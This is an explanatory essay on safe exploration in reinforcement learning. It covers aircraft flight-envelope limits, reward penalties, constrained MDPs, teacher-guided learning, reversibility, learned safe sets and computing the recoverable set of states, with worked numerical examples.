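# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning when the limits are known in advance

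## Learning by trial and error, and what it means for the limits to be known

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trying actions and receiving a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. Nobody shows the agent the right action in advance, so it has to experiment. On a real machine, some experiments destroy the machine. Safe exploration is the study of how an agent can experiment without causing such damage. This is easier when engineers can write down beforehand what must never happen, as they can for aircraft, whose manuals already contain limits on speed, load and much else.

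### The agent, its rewards and its need to experiment

At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, s, and chooses an action, a. The environment then moves to a new state, s′, and returns a reward, r. This transition may be random, with probability p(s′ | s, a) for each possible next state. If those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, then the states, actions, transitions and rewards together form a Markov decision process. The state must therefore contain everything about the past that matters for the future.

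A policy, π, is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards. Estimates of value let the agent accept a poor reward now to reach a better state later.

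*Enhanced Flight Envelope Protection* (Catak, Altunkaya and colleagues, 2024) applied this scheme to a simulated F-16 fighter. The agent had to correct excessive commands from the pilot. Its state was seven numbers: the load on the wings, the angle at which the wings meet the air, the bank angle, the roll rate, the pitch rate, the error in following the pilot's command, and the pressure of the airflow. Its action was a corrective pitch rate (the speed at which the nose rises or falls) between −20 and +30 degrees per second. It received a reward of 0.1 for every step it survived and was penalised for following the pilot badly or exceeding a limit. The discount factor was 0.99, so a penalty of 600 a hundred steps ahead counted as about 220. Each trial began only 500 metres up, but the state did not include height, so the agent's learned behaviour could not depend on its distance from the ground.

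The basic scheme also doesn't mark any state as forbidden. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) introduces costs and constraints only in later chapters, as an extension of the framework of states, actions and rewards.

An agent must explore because if it finds a fairly good action early and always repeats it, it never learns whether another is better. Under the simplest exploration rule, ε-greedy, the agent takes the action it currently rates highest with probability 1 − ε and a random action with probability ε. With ε = 0.1 and ten decisions a second, it makes one random choice per second on average. Where the action is a continuous quantity such as a pitch rate, designers more often add random noise to the action the policy proposes, as Catak and colleagues did. Neither rule takes account of whether the present state can tolerate the deviation. Noise keeps the agent near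 its usual behaviour, but early in training that behaviour is itself close to arbitrary. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats every interaction as exploration, even without added randomness, because the agent is unsure how the system will respond to any action.

One remedy is a large penalty for crashing. Catak and colleagues used two such penalties. The agent lost 400 if at least two of the three protected quantities (angle of attack, load factor, pitch rate) stayed over their limits for two seconds, and 600 if any one of them exceeded its limit by 50%. Either event ended the trial. They also used milder penalties, but those for load factor and pitch rate were zero until the aircraft reached the limit. An agent that has never exceeded the load limit has therefore received no information about it. It needs a few violations before it can generalize to similar states.

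For angle of attack, the cost began earlier, at 90% of the limit, which gives the agent a faint warning. At the limit, the formula yields a cost of about 0.012 before weighting, compared with a reward of 0.1 for surviving the step. The designers could place the warning there only because they already knew the limit. Making the agent rediscover by violation something its designers could have told it does no harm in a simulator, but it is a strange way to use that knowledge on a real aircraft.

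### Where an aircraft's limits come from

The flight envelope is the range of conditions in which an aircraft can fly safely. Autenrieb (2025), in *A Quadratic Programming Approach to Flight Envelope Protection Using Control Barrier Functions*, names speed, load factor, altitude and angle of attack among its critical quantities.

The angle of attack is the angle between the wing's chord (the straight line from its front edge to its back edge) and the oncoming air. Raising the nose increases both this angle and the lift, up to a critical angle. Beyond that angle, the airflow separates from the upper surface, lift drops sharply and the wing stalls. *Aerodynamics of Flight*, a chapter from the handbook for pilots published by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, puts the critical angle at roughly 16 to 20 degrees, depending on the design. Because the limit is an angle, it is a mistake to write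 it down as a minimum speed. An aircraft diving at 100 knots will stall if the pilot pulls back sharply enough, because the nose comes up at once while the flight path takes time to follow. The published stall speed holds only for coordinated, unaccelerated flight at a particular weight.

Load factor, n, is lift divided by weight, in units of g. It is 1 in level flight, 2 in a level turn banked at 60 degrees and 5.76 at 80 degrees. Here the limit comes from the aircraft's structure. US rules set it at +3.8 and −1.52 for normal category aircraft, +4.4 and −1.76 for utility, and +6 and −3 for acrobatic.

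Dynamic pressure is ½ρV², where ρ is the density of the air and V the speed. Lift and drag at a given angle of attack are proportional to it, so doubling the speed quadruples both. At 18,000 feet, where the air is half as dense as at sea level, the same true speed produces half the dynamic pressure. Maximum speed also depends mostly on the aircraft's structure. Autenrieb gives the example of flutter, a vibration that the airflow amplifies until parts of the aircraft break.

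These limits interact, and engineers plot them together as load against airspeed. The FAA's example is an aircraft that stalls at 64 mph in level flight and must not exceed 4.4 g or 225 mph. Its wings can produce at most 2 g before they stall at 92 mph, 3 g at 112 mph, and 4.4 g at 137 mph. Below 137 mph, the wings therefore stall before they can exceed the load limit, at least after a single pull on the controls in smooth air. A full pull at 120 mph stalls the wings, but the same pull at 160 mph can generate about 6 g and damage the aircraft. No list of dangerous actions could capture this, because whether an action is dangerous depends on the state in which the agent takes it.

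Minimum height differs from the rest in that it comes from the terrain. The aircraft's designers cannot supply it without a map.

Control engineers write all such limits in one form, c(x,u) ≤ 0, where x is the state and u the action (their letters for s and a). The function c is negative inside the limit, zero on it and positive beyond it. For a utility-category aircraft with a top speed of 225 mph the list might begin like this:

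| Limit | Origin | Inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack, α | Aerodynamics (stall) | α − α_max ≤ 0 |
| Load factor, upward | Structure | n − 4.4 ≤ 0 |
| Load factor, downward | Structure | −1.76 − n ≤ 0 |
| Speed, V (mph) | Structure | V − 225 ≤ 0 |
| Dynamic pressure | Structure | ½ρV² − q_max ≤ 0 |
| Height, h | Terrain | h_min − h ≤ 0 |

*Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) separates constraints on the state from constraints on the input, meaning the action. Most of the rows above concern the state. The range of a control surface is a constraint purely on the input. For example, the fins of the missile that Autenrieb models turn at most 30 degrees either way. Load factor involves both, because in his equations it depends on the angle of attack, which is part of the state, and directly on the fin deflection, which is the action. The permitted load factor also varies with airspeed V,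 so the fixed 4.4 in the table simplifies some function n_max(V).

Some of what appears in these inequalities is outside the agent's control. According to *Flight Maneuvers & Gusts*, a textbook chapter, vertical gusts can load an aircraft as heavily as its manoeuvres do, or more. The aircraft could therefore exceed the limit even if the agent chose an otherwise harmless action.

### Limits, dynamics and recovery

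A complete list of inequalities specifies which conditions are acceptable, but not which actions lead to unacceptable ones. To work that out, the designer needs the dynamics, the rule by which the present state and action produce the next state. The list also does not provide a way to recover, meaning actions that bring the machine back when it nears a limit.

A designer can know a system's limits without being able to predict whether the system will stay within them. For example, a common form of flight envelope protection clips the pilot's command: if the pilot asks for an angle of attack of 25 degrees and the limit is 18, the controller receives 18. The aircraft may still exceed the limit, as Autenrieb explains, because clipping ignores how the aircraft and its controller respond, and they may overshoot 18 degrees.

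Recovery is a further matter. The FAA describes two aircraft that have strayed into a canyon 5,000 feet wide and try to turn back, both at a bank of 30 degrees. The radius of a turn in feet is V²/(11.26 tan φ), with V in knots and φ the bank angle. At 120 knots the turn takes 4,430 feet and the aircraft gets out. At 140 knots it takes 6,028 feet and the aircraft hits the wall. Both pilots knew the limit perfectly well. The formula is a piece of the dynamics, and with it one can work out that at 140 knots a bank of about 35 degrees would just have fitted. Yet a formula is not a manoeuvre. Somebody has to search it for a way out, check that the steeper bank will not stall the wing, and have the answer ready before the wall arrives. (The FAA's own advice is that slowing down would often have been better than banking harder.)

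A designer can also know how to recover from a violation without knowing the dynamics in detail. Pilots learn to leave a stall by lowering the nose and letting the speed build up, without needing any equations. But the manoeuvre may use up a lot of height, so ending one violation risks causing another. If the load sits too far aft, the elevator may not be strong enough to lower the nose, and the aircraft stays stalled until it hits the ground. A recovery is only as useful as the designer's knowledge of which states it works from, and some states break no limit but allow no recovery.

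### How strictly, and at what time

A hard constraint must hold at every step. The agent may break a soft constraint for a penalty, or within a budget, as in the constrained Markov decision process. *Safe Learning in Robotics* adds an intermediate level for constraints that must hold with a certain probability. It also notes that designers mix the levels in practice, typically using hard limits on the input, while limits on the state may be soft.

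A penalty in the reward is a soft constraint, however large the penalty. An agent that maximizes expected return will accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 600 points in exchange for anything worth more than 0.6 points. Multiplying the penalty by ten raises that threshold to 6 points, but the agent will still risk breaking the limit for a larger gain.

Most research on safe reinforcement learning nevertheless uses soft constraints, because they don't require an explicit model of the dynamics. As the survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, the agent instead learns about safety from experience, but it remains free to explore every state and action, including unsafe ones. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints where even one violation would be catastrophic, as with attitude limits in aerospace.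 Hard constraints require accurate models and keep the machine somewhat further from the limit than necessary. Soft constraints suit exploration in simulation, limits that express a preference, and violations that the machine can recover from, such as going slightly too fast.

An aircraft's structural limit has a reserve, but the limit set by terrain does not. US rules require the structure to carry one and a half times its limit load without failing. A utility aircraft with a limit load of 4.4 g may therefore bend or suffer some damage at 5 g, but it should hold together up to 6.6 g. The FAA tells pilots not to treat 4.4 g as a soft limit and 6.6 g as a hard one, because the reserve is there for unexpected conditions. The same advice seems right for a learning agent, because an agent that uses the reserve for experiments has none left for a gust.

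Safety during training means that the agent breaks no limit while it is still learning, and safety of the finished policy means that it breaks none afterwards. Neither implies the other. The agent of Catak and colleagues kept the simulated F-16 inside its envelope in both tests with a steady pitch command, although nothing had blocked violations during training. An agent that learns behind a protective device may never break a limit during training but also learn nothing about the limits, so it may break them once the device is removed.

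When training takes place entirely in a simulator, only the finished policy needs to be safe. For this case, the review of Lyapunov and barrier methods recommends discouraging violations softly through the reward during training and putting a hard filter on the actions at execution. This is sensible when training and execution are separate. When an agent has to learn on the aircraft itself, they coincide, so the hard protection must be in place before the first action. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses the term in its title only for methods that give hard guarantees during both learning and deployment.

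## The kinds of safe exploration and what each needs to know

Researchers use the term "safe exploration" for several kinds of protection. One is hard protection from the first action, and most of the others guarantee less. The strength of a method's guarantee depends largely on what is known before learning starts.

García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, divided the field into methods that change what the agent optimizes and methods that change how it explores. The first kind account for risk in the objective instead of maximizing expected return alone. The second kind keep the original objective and use outside knowledge or a running estimate of risk to guide what the agent tries. García and Fernández concede that the categories overlap, since changing the objective also changes how the agent explores. They also observe that most work on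 objectives aims for a safe policy at the end of training and relies on ordinary random exploration to get there. Such exploration can be unsafe during training, which matters more than a method's category when the machine can break.

### Changing the objective

The simplest way to change the objective is to add penalties, as Catak and colleagues did for their F-16 agent. A more cautious change is the worst-case criterion, under which the agent picks the policy whose worst possible return is highest. García and Fernández reproduce a small example by Heger with two policies. Leaving aside a term common to both, the first has an expected return of 311 and a worst case of 44, while the second always returns 310. An agent that maximizes expected return chooses the first, while a worst-case agent chooses the second and accepts an expected return one point lower.

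A worst-case criterion ranks policies by their worst possible outcome, however unlikely that outcome is. If every action carries some tiny chance of a crash, all policies have the same worst case, and the criterion cannot be used to rank them. Gaskett tested a worst-case learner in a grid world with cliffs and random slips, and found that its pessimism did more harm than good.

Risk-sensitive objectives are milder, and commonly subtract a multiple of the variance of the return so that the agent prefers predictable outcomes. But predictable outcomes can be unsafe, since an aircraft that crashes on every flight has a very consistent return. García and Fernández illustrate this with a grid world by Geibel and Wysotzki, in which 21% of moves go astray. A policy that heads for the dangerous squares shows no more variance there than one that heads for the goal. Geibel and Wysotzki therefore measured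 risk as the probability of ending in an error state, which seems to be the right measure. However, their agent estimates that probability from experience, so it has to enter error states repeatedly before the estimate is reliable. Designers who know the limits can label the error states in advance, but the agent still needs to know the probability of reaching one.

### A budget for violations

Most current work uses the constrained Markov decision process, which keeps danger out of the reward and gives it an account of its own. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, set it out as follows. Besides the reward r, each step produces a cost c, for example 1 if the step breaks a limit and 0 otherwise. (This c is a running charge, unlike the constraint function in the table of aircraft limits.) The agent must solve

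maximize J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]  subject to  J_c(π) = E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d,

where E is the average over everything random and d is the budget. There can be several costs, each with its own budget.

The standard way to solve this is to turn the constraint back into a price. The Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d),  with λ ≥ 0.

For a fixed λ, the term λd does not depend on the policy, so the agent has an ordinary learning problem with reward r − λc. The multiplier λ is a penalty per unit of cost, like the F-16 agent's 400 and 600 points, except that the algorithm sets it. After each round, the algorithm applies λ ← λ + α(J_c(π) − d), where α is a step size, and keeps λ at or above zero. If the budget d is 0.01 violations per flight, the current policy averages 0.05, and α is 100, the penalty rises by 4 points. When the agent is under budget, the penalty falls.

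This settles how large the penalty should be, but λ rises only when the cost exceeds the budget. An agent that starts with a low λ therefore has to commit violations before the penalty is large enough to deter them. In theory, setting d = 0 makes the budget a hard limit, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if violations have probability zero. In training, however, it only means that λ rises after every violation and never falls.

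*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) tries to keep the intermediate policies within budget as well. The algorithm runs the current policy and uses the data to estimate how a small change to it would alter the return and the cost. It then makes the change with the best estimated return, subject to two conditions: the estimated cost must stay within d, and the new policy must choose its actions with nearly the same probabilities as the old one, because the estimates are accurate only for similar policies. If the current policy is over budget and no such small change would bring it back, the algorithm takes a step aimed only at reducing the cost. The paper proves a bound on how far a new policy can exceed the budget. The bound contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 for γ = 0.99, so it gives some reassurance about how the algorithm tends to behave but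 is too loose to certify a system such as an aircraft. The first policy is usually close to random and may be far over budget before any correction begins. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) lists constrained policy optimization among the methods that do not ensure safety during learning.

A policy that keeps to its budget may still do things an engineer would not accept. An undiscounted budget that allows a 1% chance of violation per flight permits an average of 100 violations over 10,000 training flights. At that rate, the chance of completing 100 flights without a violation is about 37%. For a 95% chance of completing all 10,000 without one, the risk per flight would have to be about 1 in 195,000.

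The average also does not depend on how the violations come about. Kushwaha and colleagues recall a classical result by Altman that the best policy for a constrained process may have to choose actions at random, because a mixture can use up the budget exactly. If a reckless manoeuvre always breaks a limit and always earns more than the safe one, the optimal policy deliberately performs it on one flight in a hundred.

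Discounting makes this worse because later violations count for less. At γ = 0.99 and ten decisions a second, a violation 50 seconds into the flight counts as 0.0066. An agent that is certain to crash at that moment, but at no other, is therefore within a discounted budget of 0.01. As and colleagues avoid this particular problem by adding up costs over a fixed number of steps without a discount.

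Budgets still suit wear, fuel and discomfort, where the total matters. Other limits must hold at every step, and Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a drone's permitted altitude range, z_min ≤ z ≤ z_max. They note that such limits are hard to learn under and that designers often enforce them with an external mechanism. Some researchers instead give each state its own budget. According to *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), methods that make the finished agent safe in each state often need little prior knowledge, while methods that keep the agent safe during training typically assume known or stable dynamics, or a safe controller to start from.

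Work on deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks represent the policy, supports this. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) treats it as typically impossible to guarantee that such an agent never runs a policy outside the permitted set during training. Researchers therefore count the violations accumulated in training as well as those expected of the final policy. Neither count measures whether the agent completes its task. In a small grid world called Island Navigation, an agent without explicit information about safety soon gave up exploring and moved back and forth between two squares. It avoided failure but never reached the goal, so a benchmark that reported only violations would have rated it highly. An agent that had such information explored more of the map.

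### Learning from somebody who already knows

García and Fernández argue that an agent cannot avoid all harm in a dangerous environment without some outside knowledge, because it would have to enter a bad state to learn that the state is bad. Much of their survey therefore covers ways to pass a teacher's knowledge to the agent.

Designers can use the teacher's behaviour as a starting point. The winner of a 2009 competition in simulated helicopter control began with neural networks that copied error-free teachers and allowed only slight changes to those networks. This reduces crashes but doesn't prevent them all, because improving on the teacher means trying things the teacher didn't do.

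Abbeel and Ng recorded a teacher demonstrating the task, used the recordings to learn a model of the helicopter's dynamics, and optimized a policy in that model before testing it on the real helicopter. Nearly all the trial and error happens in simulation. The learner can end up better than its teacher, but it has no guidance from the recordings in states that no demonstration visited.

The remaining approach is to ask a teacher for help, which requires the agent to know when to ask. Clouse's agent asked for advice whenever its estimated values for all the available actions were close together, which he took as a sign that it was unsure. This fails in a maze, where the agent can usually undo a wrong turn, so all the actions really are about equally good. García and Fernández used unfamiliarity instead. Their agent measured the distance from its current state to the nearest one it had already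 visited safely, and let the teacher choose the action when that distance exceeded a threshold θ. They later judged that a sudden switch at θ might come too late, so they made the probability of following the teacher rise gradually with the distance.

The method of Geramifard and colleagues comes closest to the case of known limits. Their agent has a function that marks the forbidden states and a model with which it estimates whether a proposed action risks leading to one. If so, a teacher's action replaces it. The teacher thus acts as a backup controller, a trusted controller that takes over when the machine is in danger. García and Fernández object that somebody has to specify the forbidden states correctly and that somebody has to know at least part of the dynamics. These objections are fair, but they apply to any method that offers the same guarantee.

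### Moves that the agent can take back

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines safety as not getting stuck, which is useful when nobody can list the dangerous states. An environment is ergodic if the agent can get from any state to any other by some policy, so that no mistake is final. For most exploration algorithms, the proof that they work assumes an ergodic environment. This assumption is false for most physical machines. A crashed helicopter, for example, cannot fly back to where it started.

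Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require the agent to preserve the possibility of return. The agent starts from a home state s₀ and follows an exploration policy πₒ. At a random time T somebody recalls it, and it switches to a return policy πᵣ. The exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a single return policy for which

E[Pr(the agent reaches s₀ from S_T using πᵣ)] ≥ δ.

The average covers both random events and the agent's uncertainty about the dynamics, represented as a probability distribution over possible environments. With δ = 0.99, a helicopter that is called back gets home 99 times in 100 if the distribution is sound.

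The words "a single return policy" matter because a way home can exist on every possible map without the agent knowing which one to take. Suppose two maps are equally likely. The way home leads through the upper corridor on one and the lower corridor on the other, and a wrong choice is fatal. An agent that sets out without knowing which map is true has only an even chance of getting home. Planning with the average of the possible maps is also unsafe. Suppose a gate either always opens or never opens, with equal odds. In the average model, each push has a one-half chance of opening the gate, so an agent that keeps pushing is certain to get home eventually. In reality, the agent has an even chance of never getting in.

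Moldovan and Abbeel also object to defining safety by a list of safe states, because the danger can depend on how often the agent does something. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to rely on known limits. If a move ends in a trap one time in ten, the agent has a 90% chance of return after making it once, but only about 35% after making it ten times. The state and the action are the same in both cases, so no list can separate them. The objection is correct where designers tolerate some probability of failure. Where they tolerate none, they forbid the move, and a list of permitted states and actions works again, though it may permit very little.

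Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. Moldovan and Abbeel solve a stricter problem instead. First they compute the best policy for returning home in the average environment, with a deduction wherever the dynamics are uncertain. This gives a lower bound on the true chance of getting home from each state. Then they look for the policy that explores most while keeping this bound, averaged over the possible recall times and reduced again for uncertainty, at or above δ. This second step is a constrained Markov decision process with the chance of getting stuck as the cost, which is one reason García and Fernández class the method as a change of objective.

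The deductions make the agent more cautious than it needs to be. In one of the test grids, moving east was safe with probability 0.8, because only one of five possible heights for an unseen square would have blocked the way back. The algorithm estimated the risk at 0.4 instead of 0.2, so it moved east only when δ was 0.6 or less. The standard explorer that Moldovan and Abbeel used for comparison, which favors unfamiliar states, got stuck before seeing the whole map.

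Reversibility is a good general rule, but it doesn't guarantee that an agent stays within a limit. A utility aircraft that pulls 5 g exceeds its structural limit, yet it may well fly home afterwards. Anyone who knows the load limit should therefore state it rather than rely on reversibility to imply it. The designer also has to define "home" carefully, because burning fuel breaks no limit but can't be undone in flight.

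### Limits that the agent has to discover

In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016), the agent instead knows exactly where each action leads, but not which states are safe. A state s is safe if its safety value r(s) is above a threshold h, and the agent learns these values from noisy measurements as it explores.

To do this, the agent needs two assumptions. Turchetta and colleagues assume that a set of starting states is certainly safe and that safety changes smoothly, so neighbouring states have similar safety values. For example, if the value at a visited state is at least 5 units above the threshold and can change by at most 1 unit per metre, every state within 5 metres is safe. The agent uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the value at each unvisited state and gives a margin of error,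 and it relies on the pessimistic end of that margin. Before entering a new state, it checks that the state is safe and that it can get there and back through safe states. Of the states that pass and might enlarge the safe set, it measures the one whose value is most uncertain, then repeats the procedure. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent never enters an unsafe state and eventually explores all that it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy.

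Turchetta and colleagues tested the method on real height data from Mars, with a simulated rover that could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees but worked with a limit of 25. The area measured 120 by 70 metres and included a hill the rover could not climb and a crater it could not leave. The rover explored over 80% of the safely reachable area within 525 measurements, without attempting an unsafe move. It needed both the check on slopes and the check on getting back. When they removed the check on getting back, the rover soon reached a place from which it had no safe path onwards. When they removed the check on slopes, it went over the edge of the crater.

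The proof doesn't cover the test run that Turchetta and colleagues report. They used a narrower margin of error than the proof requires, because the required margin made the agent too cautious, and they had to tune the statistical model to get behaviour that was both safe and useful.

The designers knew the rover's limit, a slope of 30 degrees, but they didn't know the terrain. An aircraft's minimum height also depends on the terrain. But the aircraft can measure its angle of attack directly, and nobody needs to explore to learn which values are too high.

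As and colleagues apply the same gradual enlargement to whole policies. ActSafe, their algorithm, knows the cost function but not the dynamics, and begins with at least one policy that keeps within the budget. It maintains a collection of all the models that fit the data so far, and charges each policy with the highest expected cost that any of them predicts. A new policy π joins the safe set if an existing member π′ satisfies

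P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d,

where P is that pessimistic cost and D is an upper bound on how much the difference between the two policies could add to it. For a fixed number of episodes the agent flies whichever safe policy would teach it most about the dynamics. Only then does it turn to the reward.

With high probability, every policy that ActSafe tries during training has an acceptable average cost, which neither the Lagrangian method nor constrained policy optimization ensures. A single flight may still break a limit, because the budget applies only to the average. The proof holds for smooth dynamics and an idealized version of the algorithm. As and colleagues report that a practical version, learning from camera images on standard benchmarks such as Safety Gym, committed significantly fewer violations than its competitors, but a structural limit must never be broken.

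### Restriction to limits that are already known

In a 2011 workshop paper with the same title as their later one, Moldovan and Abbeel listed a simpler option, which is to keep the system inside a set of safe states that an expert has specified. They thought this suitable for a robot helicopter, because experienced pilots can state the ranges of pitch, roll, yaw, position and velocity from which it would land safely if the controls shut down. These ranges are narrower than the helicopter's limits because they include only the conditions from which it can still be saved.

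*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses the term bounded exploration for letting an agent explore freely in a part of the state space that its designers know is safe. In that region, even the worst action does only limited harm, or harm that can be undone. For example, a quadcopter high above the ground can try any action, because a person or another policy has time to rescue it. If the agent has a model of the dynamics, it can also predict where an action would lead and reject any that would take it out of the safe region.

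Suppose a quadcopter falls freely for the two seconds a rescuer needs to take over. It drops about 20 metres and reaches about 20 metres per second. If its rotors can produce thrust equal to twice its weight, it needs another 20 metres to stop. The floor for free exploration is therefore about 40 metres above the ground, and it would have to be higher if the worst action could drive the machine downwards under power. To calculate this floor, the designer needs to know the dynamics, the thrust and the rescuer's reaction time, as well as the rule that the quadcopter must not hit the ground.

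Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, show what remains possible when the limits are known and the dynamics are not. Their agent can see which states are unsafe within a certain number of steps, but it has to learn the probability of each transition by counting outcomes. From the counts it calculates an expected risk ρ̄ for each action and a variance V that reflects how little it has seen. It can then be confident at level C that the true risk is below

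Φ = ρ̄ + √(V·C/(1 − C)).

This confidence grows slowly. Suppose an action has one safe and one unsafe outcome, and the agent starts as if it had seen each of them once. After eight safe trials, ρ̄ is 10% and the agent can be 90% confident only that the risk is below 37%. After 98 safe trials, that bound is still 4%. Such statistics improve the odds during training, but they cannot protect the first few trials unless the designer puts real knowledge of the dynamics into the starting counts.

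A hard guarantee of safety from the first trial therefore requires three things: the limits, a model of the machine or at least reliable bounds on what it can do next, and a way back from every state the agent may enter. Engineers have built several mechanisms on that knowledge. A shield removes unsafe actions from a finite list, a control barrier function restricts how fast the machine may approach a limit, and a backup controller takes over when the safety margin runs out. According to As and colleagues, filters on the agent's actions ensure safety but can make its exploration arbitrarily bad. The table compares what each family of methods requires and delivers.

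| Family | What somebody must know beforehand | What the method guarantees | Does it hold from the first trial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties and risk-sensitive objectives | Which outcomes are bad, and how bad relative to the reward | No bound on violations; the final policy trades risk against reward | No |
| Expected-cost budgets | A cost for each violation and a budget d | Average cost within d for the final policy, if learning succeeds | No, except with safe starting policies and smooth dynamics, as in ActSafe, and then only on average |
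| Demonstrations and teachers | Good examples, or a competent teacher on call | Usually nothing formal; the agent is about as safe as the teacher while it follows the teacher | Only where the teacher is safe and the agent follows |
| Reversible moves | A home state and a sound probability distribution over the dynamics | Return home with probability at least δ | Yes, if the distribution is sound |
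| Gradual enlargement of a safe set | A safe starting set, the smoothness of the safety value and, for Turchetta and colleagues, the exact dynamics | No violation, with high probability | Yes, if those assumptions hold |
| Hard restriction to known limits | The limits, the dynamics or bounds on them, and a way to recover | No violation at any step | Yes, if the model, the sensors and the list of limits are right |

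## From the stated limits to the states from which recovery is possible

An aircraft can satisfy every limit on its list and still be certain to break one. Suppose it is at height h above a floor it must not cross, is descending at speed v, and can accelerate upward at no more than a. If it pulls up as hard as it can, the descent stops after v/a seconds. In that time it falls

v·(v/a) − ½a·(v/a)² = v²/(2a).

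An aircraft descending at speed v, with a maximum upward acceleration of a, can avoid passing through the floor only if its height h above the floor is at least v²/(2a). With v = 20 m/s and a = 5 m/s², the hardest pull-up takes four seconds and 40 metres of height. At 39 metres the aircraft is still within its limits, but even the hardest pull-up takes it through the floor 3.4 seconds later, at about 3 m/s.

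A safety check that looks only one step ahead detects the danger too late. The aircraft needs 40 metres to pull up from a descent at 20 m/s, but at ten decisions a second it falls only about 2 metres per step, so the check detects no problem until the floor is about 2 metres away. The height needed grows with the square of the descent speed, reaching 160 metres at 40 m/s. A one-second delay before the pull-up adds another 20 metres at 20 m/s.

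The value of *a* depends on the aircraft's airspeed. The FAA's example aircraft needs about 5 metres to stop a descent of 10 m/s at 92 mph, but only half that at 112 mph, where its wings can produce more lift. At its stall speed of 64 mph, it cannot stop the descent until it gains speed. The listed limit is only on height, but whether the aircraft can stay within it also depends on its descent rate and airspeed.

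### States that are lost before they break a limit

A state is unrecoverable if it breaks no limit yet but every available course of action from it eventually breaks one. The recoverable set, which mathematicians call the viability kernel, contains the states from which at least one course of action keeps all limits satisfied forever. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, distinguish the constraint set, which the designer writes down, from a safe set, a subset of it that the machine can always stay inside. The recoverable set is the largest safe set.

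Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, called unrecoverable states supercritical. They called a state critical if the agent can still recover from it but at least one available action does damage or leads to a supercritical state. In the pull-up example, suppose the agent can also push the aircraft downwards at 5 m/s². Doing so for one step of a tenth of a second loses 2 metres of height and raises the descent speed to 20.5 m/s, from which a pull-up takes 42 metres. The state is therefore critical between 40 and about 44 metres. Above that, the agent can take any action for one more step and still recover.

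Hans and colleagues tested their ideas on a simplified gas turbine, in which more fuel yields more power but also a humming that can damage the combustion chamber. At each step the agent can raise or lower the fuel level by 0.05 or leave it unchanged. The humming is then multiplied by twice the new fuel level, so it grows whenever the fuel is above 0.5.

Suppose the fuel is at 0.9 and the humming at 1. The agent should never enter this state, because no sequence of actions can then prevent damage to the turbine. The reward nevertheless encourages the agent to enter it, since a step that ends there earns 3.2 out of a maximum of about 3.6. At this fuel level, the humming does damage only above 10. But even if the agent cuts the fuel at every step, the humming is multiplied by 1.7, 1.6, 1.5, 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2 in turn. After six steps it reaches 8.9, which exceeds the damage threshold of 7.9 at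 the reduced fuel level.

More sensors would not solve the problem. A radar altimeter can measure a height of 39 metres very accurately, but somebody has to work out that this is too low. In *A novel approach with safety metrics for real-time exploration of uncertain environments*, Mannucci, van Kampen and colleagues (2016) adapted Fraichard and Asama's idea of inevitable collision states, which are combinations of position and speed from which a robot is bound to hit an obstacle. They assume that their agent receives a warning when a forbidden state is near, but point out that no such warning exists for the states that lead there.

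### Finding the recoverable set by deletion

If the machine has finitely many states and actions, a simple procedure finds the recoverable set. It starts with all the states that satisfy the limits, then deletes every state that has no action leading to a remaining state. It repeats this deletion step until a pass deletes nothing.

As an example, let an aircraft's height be a whole number from 0 to 6 and its descent speed a whole number from 0 to 3. An action changes the speed by −1, 0 or +1 but keeps it between 0 and 3, and the height then falls by the new speed. The only limit is that the height must not drop below 0, so all 28 combinations of height and speed satisfy it.

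The first pass deletes exactly three states. At height 0 and speed 2, the aircraft can at best slow to speed 1, which takes it to height −1. At speed 3 it can at best slow to speed 2, which takes it below height 0 if it starts at height 0 or 1.

Pass two repeats the test on the 25 remaining states. At height 2 and speed 3, the aircraft can slow to speed 2 and arrive at height 0. That breaks no limit, so a one-step check would have accepted height 2 with speed 3. But pass one has already deleted height 0 with speed 2, and the other actions take the aircraft below the floor at once, so pass two deletes height 2 with speed 3.

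The third pass deletes nothing. From height 3 and speed 3, for example, the aircraft can slow to speed 2 at height 1, then to speed 1 at height 0, and then level off. The recoverable set has 24 states.

| Height | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| 2 | kept | kept | kept | deleted in pass two |
| 1 | kept | kept | kept | deleted in pass one |
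| 0 | kept | kept | deleted in pass one | deleted in pass one |

After n passes, the remaining states are those from which the aircraft can respect the limit for at least n steps. A one-step check is therefore the same procedure stopped after one pass. In this example it gets only one state wrong, but faster aircraft need more passes. With speeds up to 10 and a taller grid to match, the last deletion comes in pass nine.

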